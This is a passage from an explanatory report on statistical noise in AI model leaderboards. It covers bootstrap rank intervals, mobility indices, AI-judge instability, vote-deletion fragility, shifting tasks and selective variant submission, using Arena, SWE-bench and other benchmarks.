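A test can be designed to keep measuring old models. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 12 models that generate images from text. Its system writes new prompts continuously. In each round it picks the model with the fewest comparisons so far, chooses an opponent, and compares the two on 15 prompts. Ranks can still change when the estimated ratings don't, because the leaderboard cautiously subtracts three times a model's uncertainty from its estimated rating. On image quality, FLUX.2-klein-4B, which joined late, ranked eighth with an estimated rating of 1003, just behind a model with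 a rating of 1002. More comparisons could lift it a place just by reducing its uncertainty.

### Unchanged models as a control group

Leaderboards have a major advantage over income data because many AI models stay the same between measurements, while economists have no large group of households whose incomes they can be certain didn't change. If the unchanged models rank in a different order when people measure them again, the cause must be noise or a change in the test.

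Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) assembled such a group in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They used public records of Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, which covered 129 models. They kept 33 that developers had published as dated versions and 73 with fixed, publicly available weights, and excluded the other 23, whose names could refer to a changing model. This left about 1.26 million votes between unchanged models, 70 percent of the total.

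Even a fixed version of a model can behave differently if the company running it changes the system prompt, sampling settings or maximum answer length. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether the length of each model's answers changed over time. Eight models passed a strict test of stability. This check could still miss changes in settings that didn't affect answer length.

Their results show why a control group is useful. Voters could say that both answers were bad. Among 14 pairs of unchanged models with enough votes in both years, the share of votes saying so rose from 15.5 percent in 2023 to 23.3 percent in 2024, and it rose in every pair. The increase remained after controlling for request type and website changes, and the same voters also gave this response more often over time. Chen and colleagues conclude that people had become harder to satisfy as AI improved. But when voters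 chose a winner, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start.

A ranking based on side-by-side choices should therefore have been largely unaffected. But a leaderboard based on people's marks out of ten that were never updated might have favored older models, because those marked in 2023 would have been judged by a more generous standard than newer ones.

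A control group can also help to estimate how much developers really moved. With two classes of equal size and independent errors, the earlier formula for M leads to a simple correction:

$$M_{\text{true}}=1-\frac{1-M_{\text{developers}}}{1-M_{\text{unchanged}}}$$

If M is 0.60 for developers and 0.20 for unchanged models over the same span, the corrected value is 0.50. This assumes that the test is equally likely to put a developer and an unchanged model in the wrong class. The assumption fails if developers' ratings are closer together near the class boundary, because small errors will then put more of them in the wrong class. The unchanged models should therefore have similar gaps between their ratings, and both groups need new measurements at the second date.

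Unchanged models can also switch places because people ask for different things. A model that is good at coding may rise when more requests are about code. The control group would then show that something other than the models caused the reordering, but not whether it was the requests, the judges or chance.

### The public Arena history

Such a matrix can be built from public data, because Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards, with a date for each edition. The data cover ten arenas, including text, images and web development, and go back to May 2023 for text. Each edition includes the ratings, their estimated variances and the number of votes. Four of the arenas also have a version that adjusts for the style of the answers. Raman and colleagues used the history from March 2024 to September 2026, which gave them 422 models.

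To calculate M, one would choose two dates from the same leaderboard, with the same category and treatment of style, then match the entries, using the changelog to catch renamed models. After ranking the models that appear at both dates, dividing them into tiers and counting the moves between tiers is straightforward. If Arena changed a formula between the two dates, it would be better to score both with the same formula. Arena has promised to add recalculated past scores for two of its measures of AI agents, which would make this possible for those measures.

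But the history doesn't provide a separate second measurement of each model. Raman and colleagues faced this limit when they found that developers improved most in categories where they had been behind. If a model's rating was low by chance, the model would appear to be behind and its successor would appear to improve a lot, so noise could produce some of this pattern. To see how much, they obtained 116,257 battles from April to July 2025, split them at random into two halves and calculated ratings from each. The two sets of ratings describe the same models over the same months, so any movement in a transition matrix from one to the other would be noise.

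## Measuring the same models again: how far ranks move when the models do not

How much noise alone changes a ranking depends on how far apart the models are and how many votes or tasks the ranking uses. For two models on a fixed test, a formula approximates this effect well.

### Why small gaps reverse

Suppose models A and B attempt $N$ tasks from a much larger collection. On most tasks both succeed or both fail, so those tasks don't separate them. Let $d$ be the share of tasks on which only one of them succeeds, and let $\delta$ be A's true lead, meaning the difference between their success rates over the whole collection. On each task A gains 1, 0 or −1 on B. These values have a mean of $\delta$ and a variance of $d-\delta^2$, so their average over $N$ tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{(d-\delta^2)/N}$. The chance that B scores higher, although A is better, is about

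$$P(\text{reversal})\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta\sqrt{N}}{\sqrt{d-\delta^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A tie counts as half a reversal. The table applies the formula to 500 tasks, the number in SWE-bench Verified, and two models that differ on 15 percent of them.

| A's true lead | Chance that one draw of tasks puts B ahead | Chance that two draws disagree | Tasks needed to cut the first chance to 5 percent |
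|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 points | 32% | 44% | about 6,300 |
| 2 points | 12% | 22% | about 1,000 |
| 4 points | 1% | 2% | about 250 |

Two draws of tasks rank a pair of models differently when exactly one draw reverses their true order. If a leaderboard drew new tasks for every edition, two models 0.8 points apart would therefore swap places in 44 percent of new editions, even though neither had changed. A gap of 0.8 points is not unusual at the top, since it was the median rise in the best SWE-bench Verified score in 2025.

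The chance that a lead reverses depends on both the size of the gap and how far the models solve the same tasks. If two models each solved about 79 percent of tasks and their successes were unrelated, they would differ on about 33 percent of tasks, and a random draw of tasks would reverse a 2-point lead 22 percent of the time. If they differed on only 5 percent, the lead would reverse 2 percent of the time. A given gap is therefore easier to establish between models that succeed on similar tasks, as long as both attempt the same ones.

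### Redrawing the tasks

The formula requires the true lead, which nobody knows, and it handles only two models. The bootstrap avoids both problems by resampling the existing tasks to imitate new draws. Xu and colleagues draw 268 tasks at random from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. They keep all the entries' results on a task together, which preserves the overlap between them. Then they rank the entries again and repeat the process 5,000 times.

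The result is a rank probability matrix. The number in row $j$ and column $k$ is the share of resamples in which model $j$ ranked $k$th, with ties split evenly.

Drawing all 500 tasks each time would be more usual, but full-size resamples tend to repeat lucky leads, the weakness that Mogstad and colleagues pointed out. Smaller resamples are noisier, so they repeat lucky leads less often, but they also obscure real ones. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, one model was truly 10 points better than the other on a 500-task test, enough to win more than 99.9 percent of draws. Their smaller resamples put it first only 96.9 percent of the time.

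The two entries tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified came first in 30.5 and 29.0 percent of resamples, and the third-placed entry in 26.4 percent. For each of the leaders, the 80 percent rank interval, which leaves out the most extreme tenth of resamples at either end, ran from first to sixth. Each entry combines a model with the agent software that lets it work on code. Both leaders and one of the three entries tied for fifth use Claude 4.5 Opus, so the order at the top is partly a comparison of different software around the same model.

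Xu and colleagues also sort the entries into tiers. Starting from the top, they add entries in order as long as the rank intervals of all entries in the tier share at least one rank. The leading tier has 13 of the 173 entries, and any of them could plausibly be sixth. These 13 may well differ in quality, but 500 tasks are too few to settle their order. With 95 percent intervals, the leading tier grows to 24 entries.

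The same resamples give an estimate of how much luck adds to the top score, an effect called the winner's curse. The entry that comes first in a resample usually scores higher there than on the full test. The average excess, multiplied by $\sqrt{268/500}$ to match the noise of the full test, is 0.90 points. Subtracting it would lower the tied leaders' score from 79.2 to 78.3 percent. Of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025, 7 were smaller than 0.90 points. This comparison is only a rule of thumb, because luck had probably raised the previous records too.

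To check the correction, Xu and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark's tasks in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was 2.38 points too high before the correction and 0.73 points off after it. The table shows seven of the 14 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Estimated inflation of the top score, in points | Entries in the leading tier |
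|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 0.87 | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 0.12 | 1 |

Only two of the 14 have a single leader. The leader on Tau2 Telecom, a set of customer service scenarios, came first in 94.3 percent of resamples, and the leader on the pooled LiveBench tasks came first in 99.0 percent. The LiveBench result is firmer because its leader still has a tier to itself with 95 percent intervals, whereas the Telecom leader shares its tier with two others. A large test doesn't guarantee a clear winner. WildBench has 988 tasks and almost no inflation, but its top two entries are too close to separate.

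These results depend on treating the tasks as independent draws. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories, and an entry that handles one task from a repository well may handle the others well too. When Xu and colleagues let results on all the tasks from a repository rise or fall together, the estimated inflation hardly changed, but the leading tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. Because there are so few repositories, they regard this as a stress test and not as a better estimate. Still, it shows that the size of a tier can depend heavily on the assumption that tasks are independent.

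The method also treats the recorded answers as fixed, so resampling the tasks cannot show whether an entry would solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

### How much churn noise alone produces

Xu and colleagues do not calculate a mobility index, but the rank probability matrix contains what is needed for one. Call the matrix $R$, and suppose that two editions of a leaderboard each use a fresh draw of tasks while the models stay the same. The model in place $i$ in the first edition is model $j$ with probability $R_{ji}$. If it is, it takes place $k$ in the second edition with probability $R_{jk}$. Adding up over all the models gives the probability of moving from place $i$ to place $k$:

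$$p_{ik}=\sum_j R_{ji}R_{jk}\qquad\text{or, for the whole matrix,}\qquad P=R^{\mathsf T}R$$

$P$ is the transition matrix that noise alone would produce on average. Its diagonal adds up to the sum of the squares of all the entries in $R$, so for $n$ models the noise-only Shorrocks index is

$$M_{\text{noise}}=\frac{n-\sum_{j,k}R_{jk}^2}{n-1}$$

If two models each have a 0.9 chance of holding their own rank, the squared probabilities add up to 1.64 and $M$ is 0.36. This matches the earlier example of two classes with a 10 percent misclassification rate, because a wrong rank is a misclassification here. For the pair of models 0.8 points apart, $M$ is 0.87.

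With more models, $M$ can be high even when the rank probabilities look fairly settled. Take three models with these probabilities:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.2&0.1\\0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.1&0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix}\qquad R^{\mathsf T}R=\begin{pmatrix}0.54&0.28&0.18\\0.28&0.44&0.28\\0.18&0.28&0.54\end{pmatrix}$$

Every model is far more likely to hold its own rank than to take any other, but $M$ is 0.74. Each edition has its own noise, so a model that holds its rank 70 percent of the time in a single draw does so in both draws only 49 percent of the time.

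The first diagonal value of the transition matrix is the probability that whichever entry ranks first in one draw also ranks first in another. The published figures for SWE-bench Verified are enough to calculate it. The three entries most likely to rank first contribute $0.305^2+0.290^2+0.264^2$, or 0.247, and the rest can add at most 0.02, so the probability is about a quarter. For the pooled LiveBench tasks, it is 98 percent.

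For tiers instead of single ranks, let $s_{jc}$ be the probability that model $j$ lands in tier $c$, which has $n_c$ places. The share of models in tier $c$ that noise alone moves to tier $c'$ is $\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_j s_{jc}s_{jc'}$. If the two editions have different numbers of tasks, each has its own rank probability matrix and the product becomes $R_1^{\mathsf T}R_2$.

An observed $M$ gives reason to think that the true order changed if it is much higher than the noise-only value and the models were measured afresh for each edition, but not if it is close to that value. For models whose old scores the leaderboard keeps, the noise-only value is 0. Noise that is equally strong at both dates cannot push the expected $M$ above 1, because the eigenvalues of $R^{\mathsf T}R$ are never negative and one of them is always 1. With few models, the $M$ from a single pair of editions can be well above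 or below its expected value. Ranking thousands of pairs of resamples and calculating $M$ for each pair would show how widely it varies.

An estimated baseline is likely to be too low when models are close together and too high when they are far apart. It can be too low because $R$ is estimated from scores that already contain luck. For two equally good models, the noise-only $M$ should be 1, but one of them will be ahead in the data, and resamples partly preserve its lead. Averaged over the leads that luck could produce, the estimated $M$ would be about 0.77 with the resample size that Xu and colleagues use, and 0.67 with full-size resamples. For models that are far apart, the estimate can be too high because the resamples are small. In the simulation with a 10-point gap, the true noise-only $M$ is about 0.003, while the estimate from small resamples would be about 0.10.

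Splitting the tasks into two halves and ranking the models on each avoids the first error, because the halves share no tasks. But each half of a 500-task test has only 250 tasks, so the models would change places more often than between two full tests.

### New questions, new subjects and new wording

Resampling single tasks shows how ranks would move if the next edition contained new tasks of the same kind. A new edition might instead cover different subjects or reword the same questions. Neuhof and Benjamini compared these cases using results for 15 models on MMLU. They took 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects and used 100 wordings of each question, for a total of 570,000 answers per model.

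Grouping the answers differently changes the standard error of one model's average lead over another, but not the lead itself. The standard error determines which ranks are plausible. When Neuhof and Benjamini treated every answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. But this counts 100 wordings of one question as 100 unrelated questions, so the result applies only to the questions and wordings already in the test. They got a similar result when they treated the wordings as the sample, to test whether the order would hold with new wordings. When they treated the subjects as the sample, the intervals widened and overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth.

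The order was still much more certain across wordings than across subjects when the analysis was repeated with only 57 wordings, so the difference was not just due to there being fewer subjects than wordings.

Within a single subject, the choice of questions mattered more than the wording. In clinical knowledge, the models fell into several distinct groups and one was clearly the best, while in virology nearly all were equivalent.

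How much the ranks should change from noise alone therefore depends on what a new edition replaces. New questions on the same 57 subjects would change the ranks less than 57 new subjects would. Whether the extra change counts as noise depends on what the benchmark is for. If the subjects stand for academic knowledge in general, the choice of these 57 is partly arbitrary, and a different choice would have been just as good. But someone who only wants a model for clinical questions has no reason to average over subjects at all.

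Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, address the second kind of reader by predicting a model's rank on a new task, which might be a whole dataset or subject. For each existing task, they find the model's range of plausible ranks by testing it against every other model, much as Mogstad and colleagues do for neighbourhoods. They then combine these ranges across tasks.

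Their example is TabArena, a leaderboard of 44 machine learning models on 51 datasets of tabular data. They sort the lower ends of a model's 51 ranges and take the 13th, then sort the upper ends and take the 39th. The interval between these two values contains the model's rank on a new dataset at least 45 percent of the time, if the new dataset resembles the old ones. To reach 90 percent with the same error rate for each dataset, they would have to use the lowest of the 51 lower ends and the highest of the 51 upper ends.

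In their simulations, adding more tasks did not narrow these intervals. More tasks improve the estimate of a model's average standing, but they do not make its performance more even across tasks. The simulations also confirmed a weakness in the ordinary bootstrap. When some models were truly tied, its rank intervals contained the true ranks 66 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for intervals based on pairwise tests.

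How datasets are weighted also affects the noise. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, tested 39 models on several datasets for each type of work. On summarisation, the best model was clearly ahead of all the others. On question answering, the leading group (the best model and those statistically indistinguishable from it) had 16 models, and on topic extraction it had 7. All the datasets counted equally, although some were small. Weighting them by size would have made the ranking more precise, cutting the 16 to 4 and the 7 to 1. Dalerci and colleagues kept the equal weights because the small datasets include the ones they built to reflect real administrative work, and models are less likely to have seen these in training.

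### Running an AI judge again

Many leaderboards use a language model to judge other models' answers. Developers often assume that a judge will give the same verdicts each time if they fix its version and set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested this by having four judges mark the same stored answers from ten models ten times. In one of the tests, Arena-Hard, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model on 500 requests.

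With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two runs disagreed on 4.9 percent of Arena-Hard comparisons on average. The verdict changed at least once across all the runs on 12.5 percent of comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time.

Averaging over 500 requests removed most of the effect. Gemini's top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs. The order was less stable lower down. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which won 39.6 and 39.3 percent of their comparisons on another test, AlpacaEval 2, changed places in four of the ten runs.

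The table compares the four judges on Arena-Hard. The last three columns show how many of the nine pairs of neighbouring models had an uncertain order, meaning that the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95 percent of resamples.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between two runs | Pairs of runs with a different top five | Uncertain pairs: judge noise only | Uncertain pairs: choice of requests only | Uncertain pairs: both |
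|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 0% | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 36–56% | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 38% | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 53% | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Haiku was by far the most consistent judge, but its top five changed much more often than Gemini's. Two models were nearly tied at the boundary between fifth and sixth place, so a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them. The result is a range, 36 to 56 percent, because the two models tied exactly in three runs. The same boundary problem affects $M$.

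The last three columns show that the limited number of requests is the bigger source of uncertainty. Even a perfectly consistent judge would have left five to seven of the nine pairs uncertain. Adding the judge's noise made one more pair uncertain for Sonnet 4.5 and none for the others. Someone who estimated $M$ by rerunning the judge on the same requests would therefore greatly underestimate the noise.

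Changing the judge changed the rankings more than rerunning the same judge did. On Arena-Hard, Kendall's correlation averaged 0.90 to 0.98 between two runs of the same judge, but ranged from 0.42 to 0.87 between different judges. The lowest correlation was between Gemini and Sonnet 4.6, which put about 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. A limit on answer length cut off some of the longer answers, and the judges may have treated these differently, which could explain some of the disagreement.

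Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o Mini mark the same 200 examples per task ten times, and the uncertainty in its average marks was 0.009 to 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is larger than the average gap between neighbouring models in summarisation, which was about 0.008 because the 39 models' scores ran only from 0.46 to 0.78. Marks for the same answer varied two to four times as much between three different judges as between runs of one judge.

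These experiments reused stored answers, so they leave out the variation from having the models answer again. Ayyagari cites Atil and colleagues, who ran five models repeatedly at settings meant to remove randomness and saw accuracy vary by up to 15 percent. A noise baseline built only from resampled tasks or repeated judging is probably too low for a leaderboard that reruns everything.

### Deleting a few chosen votes

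A well-known result about Arena seems to imply far more noise than the results above. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analysed an older set of 57,477 votes, in which GPT-4-0125-preview ranked first. Removing two votes put GPT-4-1106-preview first instead. In both of those votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

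Huang and colleagues searched for those two votes. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that most support that gap, and recalculates the ratings. This measures the worst effect a small deletion could have, whereas ordinary sampling error describes how much the ratings would typically change with a new set of votes. If no other pair of votes had the same effect, deleting two at random would have changed the leader about once in 1.65 billion attempts.

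An invented example on a fixed test shows how different the two measures are. Of 500 tasks, model A solves 40 that B fails, and B solves 36 that A fails, so A leads by four tasks, or 0.8 points. Deleting five of the 40 tasks that only A solves puts B ahead, but deleting five tasks at random would do so only about once in 390,000 attempts. If A's true lead is 0.8 points, a completely new set of 500 tasks would put B ahead about a third of the time. The lead is therefore fragile, but neither kind of deletion measures how fragile it is.

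The percentage of votes that must be deleted is also a poor guide, because it falls as the sample grows. Suppose A's lead is two standard errors, or about $2\sqrt{dN}$ tasks, which many researchers would accept as a real difference. With $d$ at 15 percent, reversing that lead requires deleting about 3.5 percent of the tasks if there are 500 but only 0.35 percent if there are 50,000, even though the evidence for it is equally strong in both cases.

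Huang and colleagues found a similar range. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team in a rating of NBA teams, a smaller percentage than for any of the AI leaderboards except the main Arena dataset. The largest percentage was for MT-bench, where experts had compared six models on 80 carefully designed questions, and 92 of 3,355 votes had to be removed before Claude v1 replaced GPT-4 at the top. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions made MT-bench more robust. Its smaller number of votes and the larger gap between its leaders would also have raised the percentage.

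Worst-case deletion identifies the individual votes a lead depends on, so that someone can check them for mistakes or manipulation. It also shows that a leader's position can depend on its rivals' results against very weak models. But it doesn't give the probability that a rank would change in the next edition, so it cannot supply a baseline for $M$.

### A ranking that barely moves

Some rankings of models are very repeatable. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts that asked for a one-word answer, such as the name of a tree, a tool or a cheese. Each model normally answered each prompt eight times. A model's score is its average surprisal, which measures how unusual its answers are among those of all the other models. Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of an answer's share. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, so it scores less than 0.1 bits,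 while an answer with a 1 percent share scores 6.6 bits.

The noise is low because most models have more than 700 answers, a program marks them by exact matching, and the scores are widely spread, from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. When Parikh rescored the models leaving out one family at a time, the rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.993 with the original. The order therefore barely depends on which other models are in the comparison, but this test reuses the same answers, so it isn't a repeat measurement. A ranking based on only 31 of the 96 prompts had a correlation of 0.92 with the full one, which is also somewhat inflated because the full ranking includes those 31 prompts.

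Removing the instruction to reply in one word had a much larger effect. Parikh asked the same questions without it and took the first answer that each model settled on. The most common answers were often the same, but the correlation between the models' rankings fell to 0.58. Wording mattered little for the order of models on MMLU, where the questions have fixed answers, but here the instruction changed how the models chose among many acceptable answers.

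Even a correlation of 0.993 does not guarantee a low $M$. If the 105 models formed 52 neighbouring pairs that each swapped places, and the remaining model did not move, Spearman's correlation would be 0.9995, but $M$ would be exactly 1 with each rank as its own class.

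## How rankings have moved over time

Noise reverses the order of two models more easily when their scores are close, and scores at the top of Arena's text leaderboard have moved much closer together since 2024. The order there would now change more often even if the votes were as reliable as before. New models, revised tests and developers' choices about what to submit also change the order, and each leaves somewhat different evidence.

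### Smaller gaps on Arena

Raman and colleagues measured the gaps between the top model and lower-ranked models, averaged over eight categories of request such as coding and creative writing. The second column below shows how much these gaps shrank between July 2024 and September 2026, and the third is calculated from their figures. The error in a rating shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so when gaps halve, each model needs four times as many votes to keep noise from changing the rankings more than it did before.

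| Gap between the leader and | Reduction in the gap | Votes needed for the same churn, compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th place | 53% | 4.5 times |
| 20th place | 61% | 6.6 times |
| 50th place | 66% | 8.7 times |

Suppose one model is truly 20 points ahead of another and each rating has a standard error of 5 points. Two fresh sets of votes would rank them in different orders roughly one time in 200. If the lead shrinks by 53 percent, to 9.4 points, that would happen one time in six. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' test of image models, most of the late changes in rank were between closely matched models.

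By November 2026, scores in the middle of Arena's table were very close. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts Kimi K3 in 20th place with 1487 points and GLM 5.3 in 28th with 1482. A five-point lead means winning about 50.7 percent of votes. The summary describes Claude Opus 4.8, in 27th place, as the Anthropic model that had slipped most noticeably, but it was only five points behind 20th place.

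When scores are close together, real improvements also change rankings more easily. A developer whose new model scores six points higher than its last could climb eight places in a crowded part of the table, but none where the gaps are wide. As scores converge, both noise and real improvements therefore move models more, so a higher M in 2026 than in 2024 would not show that the benchmark had got worse. Each M needs to be compared with the value expected from noise alone in the same period.

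The narrowing could have happened without the same developers converging. If a leaderboard grows from 100 models to 300 of similar quality, its 50th model will be rated closer to the leader. Raman and colleagues show that a few companies listing many models can't fully explain the crowding, since the number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold, but new developers also joined during the period. Ratings can also converge because people ask for things that every model does well, which gives voters less to choose between. In all three cases, neighbouring models have closer ratings and swap places more easily.

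### Catching up in weak categories

If developers catch up where they are weakest, some of the movement in the rankings for separate categories is real. Raman and colleagues tested for such catching up using 106 occasions when one of 12 developers got a new highest-rated model. For each category, they compared the old model's gap to its best rival with the new model's improvement. A 10-point larger gap was associated with 4.8 points more improvement (coefficient 0.48, standard error 0.12).

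Some of this relationship is regression to the mean, since a rating that was low by chance exaggerates both the gap and the later improvement. Raman and colleagues corrected for this using the error variances that Arena publishes, and the coefficient fell only from 0.487 to 0.480.

Splitting the 2025 votes into two random halves gave a direct measure of the effect. When one half supplied the old ratings and the other the new ones, a larger gap in the first half went with more "improvement" in the second. The coefficient averaged 0.099 over 20 splits. Noise of that size would account for about a fifth of the 0.48. The votes cover only four months and three of the eight categories, so this estimate is approximate and cannot replace the main one.

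The improvement is real, but ruling out noisy votes does not show that developers were chasing the leader. Part of the improvement may be a recovery from an unusually weak model. The analysis compares each developer's gap in a category with its own usual gap there, and a developer may release a model that is weak at maths by its own standards, then return to its usual level with the next one. A further analysis by Raman and colleagues supports this interpretation. When an old model was 10 points stronger than usual in a category, its successor was only about 3.6 points stronger than usual, and the strength of the best rival made no detectable difference. The pattern resembles that of the chemists whose output varied from year to year around a steady tendency.

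Some developers' relative strengths and weaknesses lasted through all 11 quarters of data. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer's score was always above or always below what its overall level and the category's difficulty would predict. Anthropic was always weaker than predicted in English, for example, and Cohere was always stronger in creative writing. If each quarter's result were an independent coin toss, only about one combination in a thousand would be this consistent. But the quarters aren't independent, because a developer's best model can stay the same from one quarter to the next and keep most of its votes. The data therefore don't show how many of these differences would last if people rated all the models afresh each quarter.

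### The changes of leader in autumn 2026

Google regained first place on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026 with a new model, but its lead was small and the index itself had changed. On 30 September, Google's Argon scored 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google released Carbon four weeks later. By then Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5 of its index, on which Carbon scored 59, according to its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) that Carbon was 9 points ahead of Argon but only 1 to 2 ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

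| Model | Score on 30 September, earlier version | Score on 28 October, version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 or 58 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 59 |

Argon and Astra were level in September and seven or eight points apart in October. Unless one of the models was updated without a change of name, the new version of the index caused the gap. A direct comparison of the two editions would suggest that Google's best score rose by 6 points and OpenAI's by 4 or 5, even though OpenAI's entry was the same model. Google's release added 9 points when measured on version 5 alone, which is a better measure of the improvement.

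That gain is much better evidence of progress than first place is. Carbon had the top score on only four of the nine tests in the index. If the nine counted equally, a nine-point change on one test would move the index by one point, enough to erase the smaller of Carbon's leads. A different choice of tests could also have produced a different leader. On the firm's separate index of coding agents, Claude Opus 5.5 led Carbon 62 to 59, and on a test of office-style knowledge work, Carbon trailed models from Moonshot, Meta and xAI.

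Exact ties can also change the leader. 虎嗅网 notes that Google had last ranked first in April, when Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the top place with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. If a leaderboard broke such a three-way tie at random in each edition, its leader would change two times in three, even with no new models or tests.

The date of Google's rise also depends on which models a leaderboard includes. Artificial Analysis ranked both Argon and Carbon while only selected users could try them. When Carbon took first place, Google had opened Argon to paying customers only two weeks earlier and had not announced a date for Carbon's consumer release. A leaderboard limited to publicly available models would have shown no change of leader on 28 October. Either rule is reasonable, but a comparison over time should use the same one throughout, because the choice of rule can add or remove a change of leader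 even without measurement noise.

Arena's voters saw less difference between Google's two models, Carbon and Argon. In the week of 9 to 15 November, Carbon had 1526 points and Argon had 1522, so voters would prefer Carbon about 50.6 percent of the time. IT之家 treats them as joint first because the difference is within the margin of error. If their order reversed the following week, a matrix of models would show two moves, but a matrix of developers would show none because Google would still be first.

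### New tasks for unchanged models

A ranking can change when the tasks change, even if every model stays the same. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 methods for forecasting quantities such as river levels, air quality and market prices. Eight are large pretrained models with frozen weights and four are simple statistical methods. Each method makes its forecast before the outcome is known, so no developer can have trained on the answers.

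Wen and colleagues ranked the methods weekly from week 27 to week 30 of 2026. Their score measures how well a method predicts the whole range of outcomes, rather than a single best guess. First place moved among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, and several models in the middle also changed places. The pretrained models were frozen, so the changes must have come from the new data or the scoring. Wen and colleagues conclude that performance changes with the incoming data and that a single snapshot isn't enough.

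A ranking can change from week to week for two reasons. Each week may be just another draw from the same pool of tasks, which makes the reordering noise, or conditions may be shifting in ways that favour different models. As with household wealth, comparing different time spans could help to distinguish the two, because rankings would become less alike as the weeks get further apart only if conditions were shifting. Four weeks are too few for this, because they provide only three pairs of neighbouring weeks and one pair three weeks apart.

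Moirai-2.0 led the benchmark in June on the same kind of score, while the four models that later took turns in first place ranked fifth, sixth, seventh and ninth. Wen and colleagues contrast the June ranking with three fixed benchmarks, all of which put Chronos-2 first, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. They argue that fixed benchmarks miss how well models cope with changing conditions. But all three of those models also led the weekly rankings at some point, so in this respect the weekly rankings look more like the fixed benchmarks than like the live June ranking. Conditions may have changed sharply between June and July, but the forecasts may also have been combined or converted differently in the two sets of results. Scoring both periods with identical code would show which explanation is right.

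*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) gives clearer evidence of a real change in tasks. The researchers tested 19 versions of open models on sets of tasks from different years. One task was to assign a scientific paper to one of 172 subject categories from its title alone, using about two million papers from 2007 to 2022. For each of 11 target years, someone who chose the model with the best average over all earlier years would have chosen Llama-3.1-70B, but Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning was the best model in 10 of the 11 years. Thomas and colleagues call this the most severe failure of its kind in their study.

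An invented example shows how an average can stay out of date for so long. Suppose Llama leads by 6 points in papers from each of the first five years, and Qwen leads by 1 point in each of the next ten. Llama is still ahead by an average of 1.3 points over all 15 years, because its early lead was so large.

Noise is unlikely to explain this reversal. There are roughly 129,000 papers per year on average, so the standard error of a model's yearly accuracy is at most about 0.14 percentage points. Even a half-point lead would be hard to attribute to the particular papers drawn. The same models were tested on every year's papers, but the mix of papers and categories changed, and this changed which model sorted them better. If a leaderboard represents the papers that people write now, such a reversal is a real change in ranking even though no model has improved.

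Using only the newest tasks would make leaderboard scores noisier. Thomas and colleagues also study LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 programming problems released over two years, or about 44 a month. With so few problems, a model's monthly score can have a standard error of more than 7 points. If a leaderboard used only each month's problems, models with similar scores would change places largely by chance.

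Thomas and colleagues found the same trade-off in model selection. With yearly data, picking the model that did best in the latest year worked better than picking the one with the best overall average. With monthly data, it worked worse, even though the latest month gave better predictions of each model's score, with an average error about 20 percent lower. Most of that advantage came from tracking whether the tasks had become easier or harder for all the models, which doesn't affect their order. Without this shared part, the advantage fell to about 3 percent. A forecasting model that used the whole history of scores gave better selections.

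### Testing many variants and publishing one

Selective submission can change the order even when the tasks and the quality of the models stay the same. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before it released Llama 4. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 5 points. The highest rating will be about 10 points too high on average. An error of that size would have lifted the model in 28th place in November 2026 above the one in 20th. A competitor that tested only one model of equal quality would not get this advantage.

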